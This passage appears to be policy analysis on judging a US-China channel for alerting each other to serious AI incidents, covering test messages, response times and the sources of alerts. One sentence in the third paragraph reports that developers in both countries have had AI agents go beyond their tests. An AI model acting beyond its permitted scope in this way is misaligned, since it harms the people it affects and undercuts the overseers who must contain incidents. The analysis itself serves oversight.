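A year without alerts would prove very little. If an average of one serious incident a year crosses between the two countries, there is a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that none will in a given year. Silence could also mean that developers failed to notice their accidents or hid them.

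Test messages would provide better evidence. If one government sent a test every week for a year and the other answered all 52 within an hour, the sender could be 95% confident that the failure rate in ordinary conditions was below about 6%. Tests during a quarrel would be the most informative. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and if replies stopped that week, it would suggest that the channel was as vulnerable to politics as the earlier ones.

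If real alerts are sent, the most useful measure is whether they arrive before the victim has found the problem, since a later warning can only explain the incident. Who sends them also matters. Developers in both countries have had agents go beyond their tests, so if only Washington had sent alerts after several incidents on both sides, it would probably mean that Chinese developers were not telling Beijing or that Beijing was not passing on what it knew. The governments could publish the number of alerts, response times and drill results without identifying any company.
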